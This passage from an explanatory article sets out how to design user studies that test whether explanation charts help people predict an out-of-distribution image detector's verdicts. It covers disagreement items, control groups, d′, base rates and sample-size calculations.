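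Many people would probably expect the opposite, because a mark in a contrasting colour is easier to see. If so, images with such marks would make good disagreement items for a medical detector. This is a guess about what people expect, and a researcher would have to test it.

### Choosing disagreement items with a separate group

It is tempting to take the first test and pick out the photographs that each participant got wrong. This would create an improvement out of nothing. Consider a participant whose settled opinion matches the detector on 80 of 100 photographs, but who gives the answer they didn't intend 10% of the time. In the first test, this participant gets 26 photographs wrong:

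$$80 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.9 = 8 + 18 = 26$$

Eight of the 26 wrong answers were slips. If the participant learns nothing and retakes the test, they will get about 7 of those 8 right, and about 2 of the other 18 through slips in the other direction. Accuracy on the 26 photographs will rise from 0% to about 35% through regression to the mean alone.

The researcher should therefore use a separate group of people, who don't take part in the main study, to identify the disagreement items. For example, 30 people could read a short description of the detector and predict its verdict on each photograph without seeing any examples. A photograph would count as a disagreement item if at least 70% of them predicted the verdict incorrectly.

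Some photographs will still pass this test by luck, so participants in the main study will probably do somewhat better on them than the first 30 people did. This affects every group equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them. The larger problem is that the test requires many candidate photographs. If only about a quarter of photographs are disagreement items, and the study needs one for each combination, the researcher may have to start with several hundred.

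The final choice of inputs within each combination should be random. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* points out that studies using a small subset of a large dataset raise suspicions of cherry-picking, because researchers could choose the inputs on which their method does well.

### Control groups

The study would have three groups. Everyone sees the same photographs, the classifier's labels and the energy detector's verdicts while studying, and only the charts differ:

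| Group | Charts shown while studying |
|---|---|
| Chart group | Made for the energy detector |
| No-explanation group | None |
| Wrong-chart group | Made for a different detector |

A group given **no explanation** shows how much people learn from the outputs alone. In the study of blurred buses and trains, most people without heatmaps noticed the classifier's rule from its outputs. Hase and Bansal wrote in 2020 that no evaluation before theirs had included such a comparison.

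**Repeated testing.** The no-explanation group also takes the test twice, so the researcher can subtract its improvement:

$$\text{Effect of the charts} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{charts}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no charts}}$$

If the chart group improves from 50% to 58% and the no-explanation group improves from 50% to 55%, the charts account for only 3 of the chart group's 8 points of improvement.

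Researchers still publish studies in which it is hard to tell whether explanations helped participants predict a model's output. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants classified 20 texts from each of two datasets, then saw explanations and predicted the model's output for the same texts. Practice or the switch from classifying texts to predicting the model's output could have changed their answers. The researchers had also picked texts on which the models were 80% to 90% accurate, so a participant who classified every text correctly would have matched the model on most of them before seeing an explanation.

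Another solution is to give each group only one test. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) compared separate groups of people online and found that heatmaps helped them very little in predicting a network's output for new images. But a single test can't show whether one group was better from the start, as one was in the study of product reviews.

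A visible class label can let people guess that the detector flagged an image, as with the horse that the classifier called a collie. But the labels are hard to hide, because concepts in the bar charts, such as "furry dog skin", reveal the predicted class. All three groups should therefore see the labels while studying. If only the chart group knew them, the researcher couldn't tell whether the labels or the bars had helped.

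During the tests, a random half of each group would see the labels. If labels raise accuracy in the no-explanation group from 55% to 70%, people are spotting the classifier's mistakes and using them to predict flags. If the charts help only when labels are visible, participants may have learned to compare a photograph with a profile but not to tell which profile applies. The charts would still help an operator whose screen shows the label.

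**Explanations of a different detector.** The wrong charts serve the same purpose as the unrelated heatmaps in Colin and colleagues' study. If the wrong-chart group improves as much as the chart group, the improvement didn't come from information about the energy detector.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) give the reasoning behind this control in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. If researchers replace a system with one that works differently but keep the same explanation, the explanation is as convincing as before but no longer describes how the system reached its decision. They used a related control in a study of systems that answer questions and cite supporting facts, including artificial systems alongside ten real ones. One artificial system, for example, gave correct answers with randomly chosen facts.

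A control explanation is especially important when participants rate explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that most explanations increase user satisfaction, whether or not they are good or even correct. They criticise studies that compare a new explanation only with no explanation, because almost any explanation could do better than none. They also discuss placebic explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information.

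The wrong charts could make participants perform worse than they would with no charts. A participant might see a chart whose bars match the profile perfectly next to a photograph that the energy detector flagged, and give up trying to understand either. The chart group would then beat the wrong-chart group even if its own charts were useless. The researcher can reduce this problem by using photographs on which both detectors give the same verdict, and should conclude that the charts work only if the chart group also beats the no-explanation group.

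The other detector has to differ enough from the energy detector. If the two nearly always respond to the same concepts, their charts will look alike, and the wrong charts will describe the energy detector almost accurately.

### Hits and false alarms

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake that a researcher should separate. The hit rate *H* is the share of flagged photographs for which a participant predicted a flag. The false alarm rate *F* is the share of accepted photographs for which the participant also predicted a flag. Psychologists combine the two into a measure of sensitivity, d′:

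$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, this gives

$$d' = 0.84 - (-0.84) = 1.68$$

A d′ of 0 means that a participant predicts flags equally often for flagged and accepted photographs. Someone who relies on their own judgement would score 0 on the 48 photographs, because half of the photographs with each verdict are disagreement items.

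The advantage of d′ is that it separates how well people can tell the two kinds of photograph apart from how readily they answer "flag":

| Participant | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about predicting flags | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 1.68 |
| Quick to predict flags | 0.95 | 0.49 | 73% | 1.67 |

The second participant can tell the photographs apart about as well as the first but scores 7 points lower in accuracy. If charts made people more inclined to predict flags, their accuracy could fall even though they understood the detector as well as before.

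This interpretation assumes that people's impressions of flagged and accepted photographs follow normal curves with the same spread, which may not be true. The formula also fails if someone predicts a flag for all 24 flagged photographs, because *z*(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of photographs, which turns 24/24 into 24.5/25, or 0.98. The researcher should apply it to every participant's hit rate and false alarm rate.

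### From the test to ordinary use

In the test, half of the photographs are flagged. In use, a detector might flag only 2% of inputs, and this changes what a good score means. Take the participant with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, and 10,000 inputs. The detector flags 200 of them, and the participant correctly predicts 160 of those flags. But the participant also predicts flags for 20% of the 9,800 accepted inputs, which is 1,960:

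$$\frac{160}{160 + 1960} \approx 7.5\%$$

So only 7.5% of the predicted flags are right, compared with 80% in the test. The participant's overall accuracy is still 80%, but someone who never predicted a flag would reach 98%.

People who know that flags are rare would probably predict fewer of them. With the same d′ of 1.68, a participant who lowered their false alarm rate to 1% would have a hit rate of only about 26%, but about 35% of the flags they predicted would be right. Researchers should tell participants how common flags are in the test and report hit and false alarm rates so that readers can redo this calculation for their own system.

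Disagreement items are also much more common in the test than in use. The researcher can correct for this by weighting the results. The participant who learned from the charts got 25% of the disagreement items and 74 of the 76 other items right. If disagreement items make up 24% of ordinary inputs, the expected accuracy is

$$0.24 \times 25\% + 0.76 \times 97.4\% \approx 80\%$$

The test with equal numbers of both kinds is therefore better for checking whether people learned something, while the weighted score indicates how much difference that learning would make in practice. The weights also have to account for how common each verdict, origin and class is.

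### How many people to recruit

The number of participants depends on how much people's results vary and on how small an effect the researcher wants to detect. In the study of product reviews by Novoa-Paradela and colleagues, the change in accuracy had a standard deviation of 13.8 points in the SHAP group. To compare two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

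Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to be detected. The number 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, meaning that a study of a useless explanation would have a 5% chance of a false positive. The number 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the probability of a significant result if the difference is real. For a difference of 5 points:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 13.8^2}{5^2} \approx 120$$

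The required number grows quickly as the difference gets smaller:

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 30 |
| 5 points | 120 |
| 3 points | 333 |
| 2 points | 748 |

The study needs 360 people across three groups. It makes two main comparisons, because the chart group must outperform both of the others. If the researcher wants to claim success on either comparison alone, each should use a stricter significance level of 2.5%, which raises the sample size to about 145 people per group, or 435 in total.

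Disagreement items can also reduce the number of participants a study needs. The participant who learned from the charts gained 4 points on the original 100 photographs and 11 on the balanced test. If these were the average effects and the standard deviation stayed the same, the study would need 187 people per group with the original photographs but only about 25 with the balanced test. A researcher can't count on an 11-point effect, however. Rong and colleagues found that explanations had mixed effects on objective measures of understanding, so planning for 5 points or less is safer.

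The figure of 13.8 points comes from another detector and a test with ten questions, so an estimate from a pilot study should replace it. A longer test would probably reduce the figure. If someone has a 72% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone gives their score a standard deviation of 14.2 points on ten questions and 6.5 points on 48. Lasting differences between people don't shrink with more questions, so doubling the number of questions helps less than doubling the number of people.

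Many studies are far too small to detect a difference of 5 points. The studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) had 34.5 users on average. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, and only 6 of those acknowledged this limitation. A study with two groups of eight and the same standard deviation would have 80% power only for differences of more than 20 points.

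A study with too small a sample will often find no significant effect even when the explanation is useful. If it does find a significant effect, it has probably overestimated the effect's size, because only an unusually large difference would have been significant.

Reporting is often poor as well. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers that tested explanations on people, 13 of which did not report the number of participants. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) summarises a survey by Peters and others, which found that most studies gave no reason for their sample size and that most generalised beyond the people they tested.

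A large sample doesn't make up for recruiting the wrong people. Schuff and colleagues argue that every evaluation applies only to a particular group of users, because people differ in their goals and background knowledge. If the charts are for engineers who repair classifiers, a study of 360 online workers can show whether laypeople understand them, but engineers might learn much more from them.

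### More photographs and more than one detector

The calculation for 120 people per group treats the 48 photographs as fixed, so it applies only to whether the charts help with those photographs. The 48 are a sample, and readers want to know whether the charts would also help with other photographs.

Suppose that the effect of the charts varies from one photograph to the next with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance of the measured effect then has one part that shrinks with more people and another that shrinks only with more photographs:

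$$\text{Variance} = \frac{2 \times 13.8^2}{\text{people per group}} + \frac{20^2}{\text{number of photographs}}$$

The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this:

| People per group | Photographs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 48 | 6.6 points |
| 1,000 | 48 | 5.8 points |
| 120 | 480 | 3.9 points |

Recruiting more than eight times as many people hardly helps, but using ten times as many photographs makes a large difference. Each participant could see only 48 of the 480 photographs, two from each combination, so that 12 people in each group see each photograph. The researcher would then use a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that treats both people and photographs as samples. However, choosing 240 disagreement items takes far more work than choosing 24.

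The same issue arises when researchers test explanations of a model's internal features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people began a study in which they had to work out what individual features of a vision model respond to. The study covered only two features, leafless tree branches and bodies of water, because these alone took participants 25 minutes on average. More participants would have made the results for these two features more precise, but wouldn't have shown whether people can understand the model's other features.

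An affordable solution is to run several studies of increasing size. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* recommends this and compares it to drug trials, where a treatment has to succeed in small trials before a large one. A first study could use 48 photographs, and a second could use 480 if the charts look promising. The Oregon State researchers add that computer science discourages large studies of existing methods, especially if they fail, because such studies present nothing new.

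Results for one detector may not apply to another. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives an extreme example, using photographs altered so that people can't recognise them but a classifier still labels them correctly and confidently. The MSP and energy detectors flagged none of these images, while the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them once the alteration passed a low level. Someone who had correctly learned that the energy detector accepts such images would be wrong to expect the same of the Mahalanobis detector.

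A study can use such differences by running the whole experiment twice, with different people, once for the energy detector and once for the Mahalanobis detector. Both runs would include photographs on which the two detectors give opposite verdicts. People who answer from their own judgement would give the same answers in both runs, so their accuracy on these photographs would average 50% across the two. If the chart groups average 65% and the no-explanation groups 50%, people must have learned something about the particular detector from the charts.

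This part of the design is also a proposal, but *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* suggests something similar for classifiers. It recommends asking people to predict the behavior of several networks that perform at different levels, to separate people's own skill at the task from their understanding of each network.

### Checks for a published study

1. What counted as a correct answer: the detector's verdict, the input's origin or the classifier's mistake?
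2. How well would people have scored by using their own judgement, or by always giving the same answer?
3. Are there separate results for disagreement items, and did people outside the main study help to choose them?
4. Did a comparison group see the same inputs and verdicts, and take the same tests, without explanations?
5. Could participants have read the answer off a class label or an explanation during the test?
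6. Did another group see explanations that looked plausible but did not describe the detector?
7. Are there separate hit and false alarm rates, and how common are flags in real use?
8. If there was no significant effect, does the confidence interval rule out one large enough to matter?
9. How many inputs and detectors did the study include, and how did the researchers choose them?
10. Do the participants resemble the people who will use the explanations?
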